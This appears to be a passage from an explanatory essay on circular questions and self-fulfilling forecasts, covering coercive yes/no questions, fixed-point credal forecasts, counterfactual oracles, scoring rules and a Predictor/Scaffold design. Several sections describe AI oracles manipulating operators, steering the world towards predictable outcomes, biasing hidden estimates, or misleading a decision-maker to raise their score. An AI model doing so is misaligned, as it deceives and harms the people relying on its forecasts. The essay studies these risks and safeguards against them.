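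| Will you decline to answer this question? | wrong | correct | yes |

"Will you do anything other than answer yes?" is the hardest of these for the default. If the system answers yes, it is wrong because it has done nothing else. If it answers no, it is wrong because it has done something other than answer yes. If it declines, it has also done something other than answer yes, so the correct answer is yes, which the system has not given. Wintein raises the same problem for Rabern and Rabern with the question "Is your answer to this question no, or do you explode?"

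The system has said nothing false, but it has left a truth unsaid. Adding another possible reply, such as "maybe", would not remove the problem, because "maybe" is also something other than yes, and the correct answer would still be yes. So a system that has to be truthful cannot also state every truth about its own replies. Omitting a truth does less damage than stating a falsehood, especially since the system can supply the missing truth in the next turn.

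"Will you decline to answer this question?" is different because only "no" is correct. Like the sentence that calls itself ungrounded, the question has one consistent answer, but no round of Kripke's construction would produce it. The strict default leaves the reply unknown, so the system declines, which looks foolish when it could have said "no".

One could allow an exception here. The system would test both yes and no while keeping everything else fixed, including its other actions, and if exactly one was correct, it would give that answer. It would then say no to the question about declining. The exception would not bring back coercion, because with the decision not to pay held fixed, both answers to the question about the million dollars are wrong, so the system would still decline.

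The system would have to apply the exception carefully when it lacks the relevant facts. Suppose a user asks, "Will you answer no to this question, or did the bridge close yesterday?" "No" is wrong whether or not the bridge closed, and "yes" is correct only if it did. If the system assumed that one of the two answers had to be correct, it would answer "yes" and assert without evidence that the bridge closed, as in Curry's paradox. It should answer "yes" only if that would be correct in every situation compatible with the information it has.

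This exception goes beyond grounded answers, because "no" becomes correct only once the system has said it. The user also gains some control over which word the system says, though not over whether that word is true. This is harmless in conversation, but the strict default is safer if another program carries out an action whenever it receives a "no".

### What the system should say when it declines

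Several obvious ways to decline are false or misleading. "This question has no correct answer" is false for "Will you answer no to this question?", because if the system declines, the correct answer is "no". "I can't answer that truthfully" is false for "Will you answer yes to this question?", because either "yes" or "no" would have been true. "I don't know" is misleading because it suggests that the system lacks some fact.

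The system can more safely describe what would happen if it gave each answer. To the liar-like question, it can say, "Whether I said yes or no, I would be wrong." To the truth-teller-like question, it can say, "I would be right either way, so you would learn nothing from my answer." To the coercive question, it can say, "A no would be wrong, and a yes would be right only if I paid you." These statements remain true after the system declines to answer yes or no.

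The system should treat only an explicit yes or no, or a statement with the same meaning, as an answer. The user can infer from a reply that declines to answer that the system did not answer no, but this does not make the reply an answer, because she could infer the same thing from silence. If everything that let her infer the answer counted as giving it, silence would count too, and declining would be impossible. The system does have to avoid saying "I will not answer no", because that sentence has the same meaning as no.

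If part of a question has a grounded answer and the user is entitled to it, the system should give that answer separately. To the question about the rain, it could reply, "It is raining, so neither yes nor no would be correct if I said it." The user then doesn't have to infer from a refusal that it is raining.

Some forms accept only yes or no. A system filling in such a form can leave the field empty, report an error or explain itself in a comment. If the form allows none of these, nothing can guarantee that its answer will be true. With the coercive question, the system would have to choose between a false answer and a million-dollar payment. The false answer is the better choice because the form doesn't allow an honest one.

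A third box on the form helps only if its label is true when ticked. The label "Neither answer is correct" would be false for "Will you do anything other than answer yes?", because ticking that box makes yes the correct answer. The label "No answer given" avoids this problem because it is true whatever the question. The software must also store this entry as a separate value. If it stores every reply other than yes as a no, it will record a wrong answer that the system did not give.

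### How much protection this gives

A coercive question works only on someone who has to answer, so a system can defeat it by declining. This defense fails if a user can require an answer again, for example by writing "You must answer yes or no" or "If you decline, you agree to pay me." The system should treat the first as a request about format that it can't always satisfy. The second is a claim about what the system has agreed to, and the system can reject it as false.

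The system should also withdraw an answer it gave by mistake rather than act to make it true. Suppose it answers yes to the coercive question without thinking, then notices that the answer is true only if it pays. If it tried to make all its past answers true, it would now pay, and a user could force the payment by getting one careless yes.

None of this helps against ordinary persuasion. A user who wants the money can forge an invoice, pretend to be the system's manager, invent an emergency or make a threat, all without asking a circular question. If the system accepts the forged invoice as genuine and decides to pay it, "Will you pay this invoice?" has the grounded answer "yes". The default makes the system rely on facts outside the question, but doesn't require it to check whether what it takes to be facts are true.

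## Forecasts that change what they forecast

A forecast can be circular without mentioning itself. If a traffic service reports that a road is clear, drivers switch to that road and fill it. If a video site predicts that a visitor will like a video, it displays the video prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) uses the first example to illustrate self-negating predictions and the second to illustrate self-fulfilling ones. Declining to forecast does not completely avoid the problem, because people may react to silence too.

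A reaction function g describes this dependence. It takes a forecast p and returns g(p), the probability of the event once p is announced. A forecast p is self-consistent if it is a fixed point of g, meaning g(p) = p.

*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) gives two simple reaction functions. Let q be the event's probability before anyone announces a forecast. Under "drift", announcing a forecast p moves the probability part of the way towards p, so g(p) = αp + (1 − α)q, where α is between 0 and 1. The only self-consistent forecast is q, unless α is 1, when every forecast is self-consistent.

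Under "reversion", an extreme forecast makes the outcome less certain. For example, supporters of a candidate may stay home if they read that she is almost sure to win. Here g(p) = ψ/2 + (1 − ψ)q, where ψ = 4(p − ½)² measures how extreme the forecast is. If her chance is 0.9 and a forecaster announces this, her chance falls to about 0.64. The self-consistent forecast is about 0.78.

### When a correct public forecast exists

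In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible because an authoritative forecast would change the economy it described. In *Reflexive Prediction*, the economists Grunberg and Modigliani describe the regress behind his argument. If a forecaster corrects her forecast for people's reaction to it, they react to the corrected forecast too, which makes it wrong again, and every further correction has the same problem.

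In 1954 Grunberg and Modigliani, and Herbert Simon in a separate paper on election forecasts, showed that a correct public forecast exists if the reaction function g is continuous, meaning that it has no jumps. For a single probability p, the difference g(p) − p cannot be negative at p = 0, because no probability is below 0, and it cannot be positive at p = 1, because no probability is above 1. If g is continuous, the difference must be zero for some p from 0 to 1, and that p is a correct forecast. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain Simon's argument by noting that a pencil line from the left side of a square to the right side must touch the diagonal, unless the pencil leaves the square or the paper.

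The theorem does not guarantee that repeated correction will reach a self-consistent forecast. If g(p) = 1 − p, the only self-consistent forecast is 0.5, but a forecaster who starts at 0.2 will alternate between 0.8 and 0.2 without reaching it. If g(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p and she starts at 0.6, she gets 0.5, 0.45, 0.425 and so on, approaching the self-consistent forecast of 0.4. Developers make such corrections whenever they retrain a model on data collected after its last release. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner set out conditions under which retraining converges to a single stable model, mainly that the data respond only weakly to the model.

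If the outcome does not respond continuously to the forecast, there may be no self-consistent forecast. Suppose an event will happen if the forecast is below 0.5 and will not happen otherwise. No forecast then matches the probability it produces, so "How likely is this event?" resembles a liar-like question. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that even with discontinuous reactions, a system can make forecasts that are correct on average if it can choose them partly at random. It can also learn to do so efficiently from the outcomes of its earlier forecasts. For whole economies, however, Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even if the economy is otherwise well-behaved, unless the prediction uses only a very narrow class of data.

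### Why several correct forecasts are a safety problem

Suppose g(p) = p, so that the event's probability equals whatever probability the system announces. A system that always announces 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, because the event happens half the time. But its average squared error is 0.25, the worst possible here, while a system that always announced 1 would make no errors. Perdomo proved that forecasts can pass every statistical comparison with outcomes and still explain none of the variation in those outcomes.

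Hardt and Mendler-Dünner therefore distinguish two ways a system can predict well, by learning how the world works or by steering it towards more predictable outcomes. They compare self-consistent predictions to echo chambers, because the data collected afterwards never contradict them. If an oracle announces a probability of 0.1 and the event then happens a tenth of the time, its records don't show that announcing 0.9 would also have proved accurate.

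*Underspecification of Oracle AI* gives the example of prediction markets on whether a particular person will find a romantic or research partner. A high probability makes the person look desirable and a low one suggests a hidden flaw, so either could affect whether anyone approaches them. If developers tell the oracle to announce whichever forecast is better for humanity, it needs good values and will be acting on the world, which they wanted to avoid by building an oracle. If it picks the forecast with the least uncertainty, the result could be much worse, because the most predictable worlds may be ones where everyone is dead.

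A training method can also leave the choice to chance. *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* describes an approach in which the AI does not optimise which self-consistent forecast it reaches. The authors consider this safer, but the result still depends on where training starts and how the search works. Requiring self-consistency also generally rules out the forecast with the best expected score, as *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) shows.

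Heitzig accepts that forecasts influence events, since people ask for them in order to act on them. He instead wants to remove the system's choice between forecasts. He proposes that the system report a set of probabilities, called a credal set, determined by a rule fixed in advance.

### Which sets are self-consistent

Let f(C) be the probability of the event if the system announces the set C. If C contains a single number p, then f({p}) = g(p). The empty set, ∅, stands for refusing to answer, so f(∅) is the baseline, the event's probability if the system gives no forecast.

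Requiring f(C) to belong to C is too weak. It ensures that the probability after the announcement is one of those announced, but the set of all probabilities, [0, 1], always meets this requirement. Asking for the smallest set that meets it may not give a single answer. In Heitzig's start-up example, where 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 are self-consistent, {0.1} and {0.9} both qualify, so the system would have to choose between them.

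The requirement also ignores what readers do with a set. A founder who reads "between 0.1 and 0.9" might decide to believe 0.9 and act accordingly. Nothing in the answer tells her not to, so the answer should remain correct if she does. Heitzig therefore calls a set C strongly self-consistent if

C = {f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C}.

The right-hand side contains every probability that could result from readers adopting some part of C. Because the two sides are equal, whichever part readers adopt, the resulting probability is in C, so they cannot make the answer wrong. Every value in C also results from adopting some part of it, so C includes nothing that could not happen.

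### The least fixed point

F(C) denotes the set on the right-hand side, so the strongly self-consistent sets are the fixed points of F. Adding values to C adds subsets without removing any, so F(C) can gain elements but not lose them. F is therefore monotone for any reaction function.

The Knaster–Tarski theorem guarantees that a monotone operator on a complete lattice has a least fixed point. A complete lattice is an ordered collection in which every set of members has a greatest lower bound and a least upper bound. The subsets of [0, 1] form a complete lattice, with intersections as greatest lower bounds and unions as least upper bounds.

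We follow Fitting's treatment of Kripke's construction and let C⊥ be the intersection of all sets C for which F(C) ⊆ C. The set [0, 1] qualifies, so there is at least one. Each such C contains C⊥, so by monotonicity F(C⊥) ⊆ F(C) ⊆ C. Since this holds for every such C, F(C⊥) ⊆ C⊥. Applying F to both sides gives F(F(C⊥)) ⊆ F(C⊥), so F(C⊥) is one of the sets we intersected. Hence C⊥ ⊆ F(C⊥), and the two sets are equal. Every other fixed point is also one of the sets we intersected, so C⊥ is the least fixed point, and it is the set the system reports.

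C⊥ is never empty, because the empty set is a subset of every set and so the baseline f(∅) belongs to every fixed point. If the forecast has no effect on the event, f always returns the same number, F always returns the set containing just that number, and the system reports a single probability. It reports [0, 1] only if no smaller set is strongly self-consistent.

The rule also favours neither high nor low probabilities. If we ask instead for the probability that the event does not happen, every p in the answer becomes 1 − p. But C⊥ can leave out some self-consistent forecasts. Heitzig offers a variant he calls even-handed, C*, which is the smallest strongly self-consistent set that contains the baseline and every self-consistent forecast.

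He also considers a simpler rule that leaves the system no choice. The system must report every probability that any announcement could produce. This set contains every strongly self-consistent set, so it is often too wide to be useful. Announcing it may also rule out some of its values, because there may be no part of the set that would produce them if adopted.

### Calculating the answer

We can build C⊥ from below by starting with the empty set and applying F repeatedly. The first round gives the baseline, a = f(∅). The second gives a and f({a}), and the third adds the reactions to the remaining subsets of those two values. The first five rounds give at most 1, 2, 4, 16 and 65,536 values, so checking every subset soon becomes impractical.

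The values may also approach a limit without reaching it. Heitzig therefore restricts the answers to closed sets, which contain their limits. If similar announcements produce similar reactions, the values from all the finite rounds, together with their limits, form the least fixed point.

It is much easier if the system may report only intervals. Whenever F returns scattered values, we take the shortest interval that contains them. Heitzig proves a simple formula for the answer under two assumptions:

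- The function g is continuous and never decreases, so a higher forecast never makes the event less likely.
- Announcing a set never produces a probability outside the range that its individual members would produce. He calls this the no-overshoot condition.

The answer then runs from the baseline a to p\*, the limit of the sequence a, g(a), g(g(a)) and so on. This limit is the self-consistent forecast that someone would approach by starting at the baseline and repeatedly correcting for people's reactions.

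The proof uses only the endpoints of each interval. Under the assumptions, F maps [l, u] to [min(a, g(l)), max(a, g(u))]. Because g never decreases, the sequence of corrected forecasts moves in only one direction. One endpoint therefore stays at a while the other moves towards p\*.

A working system also has to stop, which it can do by rounding the ends of each interval outwards, for example to two decimal places. There are then only 5,151 possible intervals, counting single numbers as intervals, and every round before the last widens the interval by at least 0.01. Rounding outwards never excludes a value that belongs in the exact answer.

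The method extends to questions with more than two outcomes, such as which of three candidates will win. Heitzig proves that a finite family of convex shapes can approximate every convex answer as closely as desired. Using such a family limits the number of rounds, but the program may still have to consider very many smaller answers in each round.

### Three worked cases

If g(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p, with a baseline of 0.6 and no overshoot, the corrected forecasts again approach 0.4, so the system reports [0.4, 0.6]. With rounding to two decimal places, the lower end goes from 0.60 to 0.50, 0.45, 0.42, 0.41 and 0.40, where it stops.

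This is the drift function with α = 0.5 and q = 0.4. If silence had no effect, the baseline would also be 0.4 and the system would report that number. A baseline of 0.6 means that silence carries information. People react to it as they would to a forecast of 0.8, since g(0.8) = 0.6.

The event that happens only if the forecast is below 0.5 is purely self-defeating. Suppose its baseline is 0.3. Because g(0.3) = 1, the second round gives [0.3, 1]. This interval contains 1, and g(1) = 0, so the third round gives [0, 1]. Every other baseline also leads to [0, 1], so the system reports that the probability could be anything.

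A self-defeating event does not always lead to this answer. With g(p) = 1 − p, a baseline of 0.3 and no overshoot, the second round gives [0.3, 0.7], and the third changes nothing. The interval theorem does not apply, because g is a decreasing function, but we can calculate the answer directly.

The start-up example has a baseline of 0.4 and a reaction function with three self-consistent forecasts, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9. If a forecast starts near 0.1 or 0.9, repeated correction brings it back to that value. If it starts just below 0.8, correction moves it down to 0.1, and if it starts just above 0.8, correction moves it up to 0.9.

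Heitzig also specifies how the founder reacts to a set. Let m be the midpoint between the smallest and largest values in C, and let w be the distance between them. Then

f(C) = (1 − 0.6w) g(m) + 0.6w × 0.4.

The wider the range, the more the ambiguity unsettles the founder and pulls her chance of success back towards 0.4.

The first round gives {0.40}, and the second adds g(0.40), which is about 0.31. The third adds about 0.23, which is the reaction to 0.31 alone, and about 0.27, which is the reaction to 0.31 and 0.40 together. In Heitzig's calculation on a grid, C⊥ ends up containing everything from 0.10 to about 0.26, along with isolated points such as 0.27, 0.31 and 0.40. It contains the self-consistent forecast 0.1, but not 0.8 or 0.9. The even-handed variant is the interval [0.10, 0.90].

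If the system can report only intervals, the least answer becomes [0.10, 0.40]. The no-overshoot condition fails for some narrow announcements near 1, but those announcements do not affect the result.

### Comparison with Kripke's construction

Heitzig's construction, like Kripke's, starts from no information, in this case the empty answer, and applies a monotone operator until it reaches the least fixed point. It always gives an answer, though the answer may be a set, whereas Kripke's construction leaves some sentences without a truth value.

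The word "least" also means nearly opposite things in the two theories. Kripke's least fixed point settles as few sentences as possible, because larger fixed points settle more. Heitzig's least set is the most precise strongly self-consistent answer, because larger sets are vaguer forecasts.

The difference matters for events that resemble the truth-teller. Suppose again that g(p) = p, and that the baseline, the probability if the system says nothing, is 0.3. Every forecast would be accurate, but Heitzig's rule reports exactly 0.3, because the first round gives {0.3} and the second adds nothing. Kripke's construction leaves the truth-teller without a value, but Heitzig's rule uses the baseline to select one.

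A closer analogue of Kripke's construction would start with the interval [0, 1], meaning that the probability could be anything. Each round would narrow the interval by replacing it with the range of reactions to the forecasts in it. For g(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p, this gives [0, 1], [0.2, 0.7], [0.3, 0.55] and so on, leaving only 0.4 in the limit. The procedure never excludes a self-consistent forecast, because such a forecast is the reaction to itself. It does not use the baseline.

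| Reaction function | Baseline | Self-consistent forecasts | Heitzig's least interval | Narrowing from [0, 1] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 + 0.5p | 0.6 | 0.4 | [0.4, 0.6] | 0.4 |
| 1 if p is below 0.5, otherwise 0 | any | none | [0, 1] | [0, 1] |
| 1 − p | 0.3 | 0.5 | [0.3, 0.7] | [0, 1] |
| p | 0.3 | all | 0.3 | [0, 1] |
| The start-up | 0.4 | 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 | [0.10, 0.40] | [0.10, 0.90] |

Narrowing better fits the default of answering only what non-circular facts can settle, because it never uses the system's silence to choose between forecasts that would all come true. Its answers can also be much vaguer, as the third and fourth rows show. Heitzig's rule avoids some of this vagueness, but its answers depend heavily on the baseline.

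### How much depends on the baseline

If the start-up's reaction function stays the same but reactions to sets never overshoot, the system reports [0.10, 0.79] with a baseline of 0.79 and [0.81, 0.90] with a baseline of 0.81. A small change in what happens when the system stays silent therefore turns a mostly pessimistic forecast into a very optimistic one.

Heitzig replies that it is right to leave out the other equilibria, because someone who honestly starts from the baseline will not reach them. This is convincing if people do start there and keep correcting their expectations. But the founder and her investors read a single report, and if they all believed a forecast of 0.9, it would come true whatever the baseline was.

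He also considers and rejects reporting the interval from the baseline to the nearest stable equilibrium. Suppose the baseline is 0.6. The nearest stable equilibrium is 0.9, so the system would report [0.6, 0.9]. But if readers settled on 0.6, the probability would fall to about 0.54, which is outside the interval.

The baseline also depends on what people think silence means. If a system usually gives forecasts and refuses only when the news is bad, people will treat a refusal as bad news. The system's habits then affect the baseline, which in turn affects the forecast. Heitzig takes all the reactions as given, so his theorems don't rule this out.

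In the first worked case, the baseline also makes the answer wider than readers need. If they adopt any part of [0.4, 0.6], the resulting probability is between 0.4 and 0.5. The answer includes values above 0.5 only because the probability would have been 0.6 if the system had refused to answer. But we cannot leave out the baseline, because without it the empty set would be a fixed point, and therefore the least one.

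The choice between the two versions of the rule also affects the founder's chance of success. By Heitzig's formula, her chance is about 0.41 if the system announces the even-handed answer, [0.10, 0.90], but only about 0.22 if it announces the least answer, [0.10, 0.40]. Heitzig leaves open which version is better. He points out that either would be a rule fixed in advance, so the system would have nothing to choose. But the designers would still have to choose the rule, and picking the even-handed version would nearly double the founder's chance of success.

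### Wide answers and unobserved reactions

The founder learns little from an interval such as [0.10, 0.90]. Heitzig argues that the answer is [0, 1] only when the indeterminacy really is that wide. This is true in his sense, since every strongly self-consistent set is then [0, 1], but his definition requires each such set to contain the baseline. With g(p) = 1 − p and a baseline of 0, the system reports [0, 1], even though 0.5 is the only self-consistent forecast. Kripke's least fixed point similarly misses the unique solution to Bae's puzzle of the three speakers.

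A wide set of probabilities can still be enough to make a decision. If a project is worthwhile whenever its chance of success is at least 0.3, it is worthwhile at every probability in [0.4, 0.6]. Heitzig suggests that a safety check could compare the highest probability of harm in the set with a threshold, then allow an action, block it or pass the decision on.

Finding out what the reactions are is harder. The system needs to estimate f for every announcement it might make, but it observes only what happens after the one it does make. This may be manageable for a traffic service, which can announce different forecasts on similar days and compare the results. A forecast about a start-up's success can't be tested this way, because the start-up succeeds or fails only once. If the system always gives a forecast, it also never observes the baseline.

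Heitzig lists this as an open question. He proposes training one network to predict the reactions and using a separate search to find the least fixed point. Training would reward the network only for accurate predictions, not for which report the search selects. This removes one incentive to steer, but the untested estimates could still be inaccurate. In the start-up example, estimating the baseline as 0.81 instead of 0.79 would change the report completely, and no outcome would reveal the error. A network with a hidden preference for one equilibrium could act on that preference by biasing its estimates of unobserved reactions.

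### Choosing within the set

A reader who receives a set may still have to settle on a number. In the start-up example, if the system reports [0.10, 0.90], the start-up will probably succeed if everyone settles on 0.9 and probably fail if everyone settles on 0.1. Under Heitzig's rule, the people whose actions determine the outcome make this choice instead of the system. That is reasonable, provided they know the choice is theirs. A founder who sees only an interval could easily mistake it for ordinary uncertainty about her prospects.

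The readers may also settle on different values. The founder might believe 0.9 while her investors believe 0.1. Strong self-consistency covers cases where readers act as though the system had announced some part of the set, but it doesn't cover a mixture of readings, which could lead to a probability outside the set unless we make further assumptions.

The least answer also restricts the readers' choice. It stops at 0.40, so the founder never learns that a forecast of 0.9 would also have come true. The system could tell her, "If everyone expected a 90% chance of success, the chance would be 90%. If everyone expected 10%, it would be 10%." These claims are about how people would react, so they can stay true whatever she and her investors decide to believe. Hearing them would still influence what everyone does, and the claims will be wrong if the system has misjudged the reactions. But she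 would learn from them that the outcome depends partly on what people expect, which an interval alone would not show.

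## Designs that keep the answer out of the question

Heitzig's oracle accounts for its own influence and searches for an answer that stays correct after people read it. Other designers have tried to change the question so that the correct answer does not depend on the reply.

### The counterfactual oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed an oracle that predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer. Suppose we ask it for a company's profit next year. In a small, randomly chosen share of cases, called erasures, no human ever sees the answer, and an automatic system scores it once the company's results are available. In all other cases, the oracle gets a score of zero and shuts down before we read its answer.

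Let F be the profit, o the oracle's answer and E the event that the answer is erased. A suitable score after an erasure is −(F − o)², which is highest on average when o is the expected profit. Only erased answers affect the oracle's total score, so its best answer is the expected value of F given E. Nobody reads an erased answer, so o cannot change F in those cases.

An answer that manipulates its readers therefore earns nothing, because it can work only if people read it, and by then the score is fixed at zero. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume the worst case, in which some message would persuade the oracle's operators to release it. Their argument still holds as long as no answer can manipulate the scoring system.

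They trained a small neural network in this way on 26 fictional companies. Each company earns between 0 and 25 if nobody reads the forecast. If people read it, the company earns 70% of what it would have earned unread, plus 60% of the forecast. The network's error fell to zero on erased answers but not on published ones. For example, the correct counterfactual forecast for a company that would have earned 6 is 6, but the company earns 7.8 once people read that forecast, while a forecast of 10.5 would have come true.

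The method depends on what people do after an erasure. If the question is whether a medical treatment will work, someone still has to test the treatment, or there will be no result to score the answer against. We also can't ask a second oracle the same question, because the first might expect this and predict a world in which we read the second one's answer. A competitor with a similar oracle could cause the same problem, since investors may read its forecast when an erasure hides ours.

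The oracle also learns slowly, because it learns only from erasures. If one answer in a hundred is erased, it needs about 10,000 questions to collect 100 scored answers. Each erasure leaves the person who asked without a forecast.

Hiding the answer removes circularity that comes from the answer's effect on readers, but not circularity in the question itself. If we ask "What is one more than the number you will give?", every number is wrong by one, even if no one reads it. If we ask "What number will you give?", every number is right. In both cases o affects F even after an erasure, so the oracle still needs a rule for declining such questions.

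### Does the answer describe the wrong world?

Heitzig objects that people who consult an oracle intend to read the answer, so the premise that nobody reads it is false. In his start-up example, the founder's chance of success is 0.4 if she gets no forecast. A counterfactual oracle would report 0.4, which is accurate only if nobody reads the forecast. Once she and her investors had read it, her chance would fall to about 0.31.

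For warnings, however, we often want to know what would happen if nobody saw the forecast. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that when we ask about future risks, we want predictions that help us prevent what they predict. Suppose a flood will destroy 100 homes if nobody prepares, and each home in the forecast prompts enough work to save 0.8 of a home. The counterfactual forecast is 100, and publishing it reduces the loss to 20 homes. The self-consistent forecast is about 56, which comes true, but about 36 more homes are lost than with the counterfactual forecast.

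The same paper describes a version in which erasures happen only in the model the system uses to work out its answer. Users then always get a forecast, but there are no real unread forecasts to check the model against.

A counterfactual forecast is also true if the system labels it properly. "If nobody had read this forecast, your chance would have been 40%" remains true after the founder reads it. She can start from that figure, but she has to work out the forecast's effect herself. Heitzig's method needs a similar figure, the baseline. Random erasure may be a better way to measure it than refusal, because people learn nothing about the company from a random erasure.

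Sometimes it doesn't matter whether people read the answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke also consider an oracle that picks its answer from a short list and whose answers people always read. They call a question "top answer preserving" if reading the answer does not change which item on the list is best. A forecast of who will win an election meets this condition if publishing it narrows the winner's lead without reversing it.

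### Why accuracy scores do not produce self-consistent forecasts

Forecasters usually get their scores from a strictly proper scoring rule, which gives the best expected score only to someone who reports the true probability. That guarantee assumes that the report does not affect the event, so it may not hold if every forecast is published.

Suppose the reaction function is g(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p, whose only self-consistent forecast is 0.4, and the forecaster wants to minimise expected squared error.

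| Forecast | Resulting probability | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.28 |

The expected error is 0.2 + 0.1p, so the forecaster minimizes it by calling the event impossible (p = 0), even though the event then happens one time in five.

We can see why by splitting the expected error into two parts:

(p − g(p))² + g(p)(1 − g(p)).

The first part measures how far the forecast is from the resulting probability, and the second measures how unpredictable the event is. At a self-consistent forecast, the first part is zero, and a small change in p hardly raises it because it is a square. The same change shifts the event's probability, which changes the second part at a rate of g′(p)(1 − 2p). The forecaster can therefore gain by moving away from the self-consistent forecast in one direction or the other, unless g is flat at that point or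 p is 0.5.

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* proves that this is the normal case for every smooth, strictly proper scoring rule. If we draw a smooth reaction function at random from a broad class, the probability is zero that any forecast strictly between 0 and 1 is both self-consistent and the best-scoring one. In the paper's simulations, which used five possible outcomes and 948 random linear reaction functions, the average straight-line distance between the best-scoring forecasts and the resulting probabilities was 0.10.

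One of the paper's examples shows how harmful this could be. A newspaper's AI system forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. The reaction function is

g(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9),

so 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are self-consistent. The forecasts 0.1 and 0.9 have the same expected squared error, 0.09, although a run is unlikely after one and likely after the other. But the system can do better than either. If it announces that a run is certain, the probability of a run rises to about 0.95 and its expected error falls to about 0.05, the lowest available.

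For yes-or-no events, a different scoring rule can bring the best forecast as close to self-consistency as we like, provided we know a limit on how strongly the event can respond to the forecast. Such rules have to penalise errors far more heavily in some ranges than in others. In the paper's example, a human forecaster would be paid millions of dollars near a probability of two-thirds and a few cents near one-half. Even then, when several forecasts are self-consistent, the rule favours either the highest or the lowest. For events with three possible outcomes, the paper proves that no proper scoring rule can achieve the same precision.

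Training can produce self-consistent forecasts if it holds the outcome fixed while adjusting the forecast. A prediction market comes close to a self-consistent forecast if no trader has much weight.

### Forecasting the result of each action

If a forecast affects an event only through one person's decision, we can ask for a separate forecast for each decision she might make. Hudson (2024) explains in *Joint Scoring Rules* that this removes the original circularity but gives the forecaster a new incentive to mislead her.

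Suppose a manager can choose plan A, which has a 50% chance of success, or plan B, which has a 25% chance. The forecaster's score is the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. If it reports both chances honestly, the manager picks A and the forecaster's expected score is −0.69. If it reports only a 20% chance for A, she picks B, whose result is easier to predict, and the expected score rises to −0.56.

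Hudson proposes using two or more forecasters and scoring them against one another. With two, each receives its own score minus the other's. A forecaster then gains nothing by steering the manager towards a predictable plan, because doing so raises both scores equally. If both forecasters claim that A has a 20% chance, either can gain by honestly reporting 50%. The manager acts on the more favourable forecast for each plan, so she picks A, and the honest forecaster outscores the other by about 0.22 on average.

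Hudson proves that if the forecasters know the true probabilities, then in every equilibrium the manager picks the best plan and receives honest forecasts for it. The method suits a single decision-maker, but a public forecast about a start-up would need a separate entry for every combination of reactions by the founder, her investors and her customers.

### The layered language of the Scientist AI Predictor

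*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that separates forecasting from publishing. The Predictor is a neural network that estimates how probable a statement is, given a fixed set of data. The Scaffold is ordinary code that decides which predictions to release. A released prediction becomes a fact about the world, and the Predictor may have to reason about it.

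Defining a language for such reasoning is awkward because every statement about a prediction can become the subject of another prediction. Bengio and colleagues therefore build the language in layers. The bottom layer contains ordinary statements such as "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030." Each higher layer adds statements about the released predictions for questions from the layer below, with each added statement giving one binary digit of a released probability. Statements within a layer can be combined with "not" and "and". A statement formed this way can never be about the released prediction for a question that contains that statement.

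The layers fix each statement's level in advance, as Tarski's hierarchy does, so they exclude harmless loops, such as Nixon's and Dean's remarks about each other, along with vicious ones. The notation also cannot express "every prediction the system ever releases", because "not" and "and" can combine only finitely many statements at a time.

Tarski needed levels to avoid a contradiction about truth, whereas a released prediction is a number that anyone can look up. Bengio and colleagues use the layers to define, without circularity, the full list of statements that a probability model needs. A single Predictor answers questions from every layer.

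### Predictions as interventions

The Predictor treats a released prediction as an intervention, as if someone had set the number from outside. If we learn that a good weather service has announced a 90% chance of rain, we infer that its forecasters have seen rain clouds. If we know that a prankster set the number to 90%, we infer nothing about the clouds, but we still expect people to carry umbrellas. An intervention therefore changes the Predictor's estimates about later events but not about the past.

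The Predictor can then estimate the reaction function g(q), which is the probability of an event if the Scaffold releases the number q. This is different from the event's probability given the data alone. Both probabilities have definite values, so the Predictor itself never has to look for a fixed point. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their formal language does not yet include notation for interventions.

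Training also must not reward or select a version of the Predictor because of the consequences of releasing its answers. If a forecast causes a bank run, later training data can include the bank run as an ordinary observation, but it doesn't improve the score of the Predictor that made the forecast. The incentive in the newspaper example then disappears.

This may not remove every source of influence. Hudson lists ways forecasters could come to exploit their influence without being trained to. A model might learn to search among possible predictions for the one with the best expected score. A model trained only on historical data might behave differently once it has evidence that it can affect events. Economic competition might also favour systems whose forecasts come true, and a rule about training does not stop customers from choosing them.

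Bengio and colleagues partly answer this. Before training starts, some share of the possible Predictors at each level of training error is dangerous. They prove that the probability of ending up with a dangerous Predictor is at most the largest such share multiplied by the factor by which training could increase that share. They argue that both the share and the factor should be small, but they have not shown this for any specific kind of harm.

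### How the Scaffold chooses

Fixed points come up again when the Scaffold selects what to release, because it searches for a self-consistent number. If there are several, it applies explicit criteria that people can audit, such as the lowest predicted probability of harm. In the newspaper example, it could release 0.1 rather than 0.9. Heitzig proposes his least fixed point as a criterion that leaves no discretion at this step, although he notes that his rule gives a set and the Scaffold releases a single output.

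A further check, the Guardrail, compares releasing the prediction with staying silent. The designers specify a harmful event, and the Guardrail withholds the prediction if releasing it would raise the log-odds of that event by at least a chosen threshold. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)). Suppose a run has a probability of 0.05 if the newspaper prints nothing and 0.1 if it prints the forecast of 0.1. The log-odds rise by about 0.75, so a threshold of 0.5 would block the forecast. The comparison assumes that silence is the cautious option, which may be false if readers take a missing forecast as a bad sign.

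If no self-consistent number exists, the Scaffold can release one that roughly minimizes the mismatch between q and g(q). For an event that happens only if the forecast is below 0.5, the mismatch is smallest at 0.5, so the system would announce a 50% chance of something that is certain not to happen. The Guardrail would not prevent this, because it responds to predicted harm and not to a missing fixed point. However, Bengio and colleagues allow the size of the mismatch as one of the criteria, so the designers could have the Scaffold withhold any prediction whose mismatch is too large, which would bring it closer to the grounded default.

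### Circularity through ordinary language

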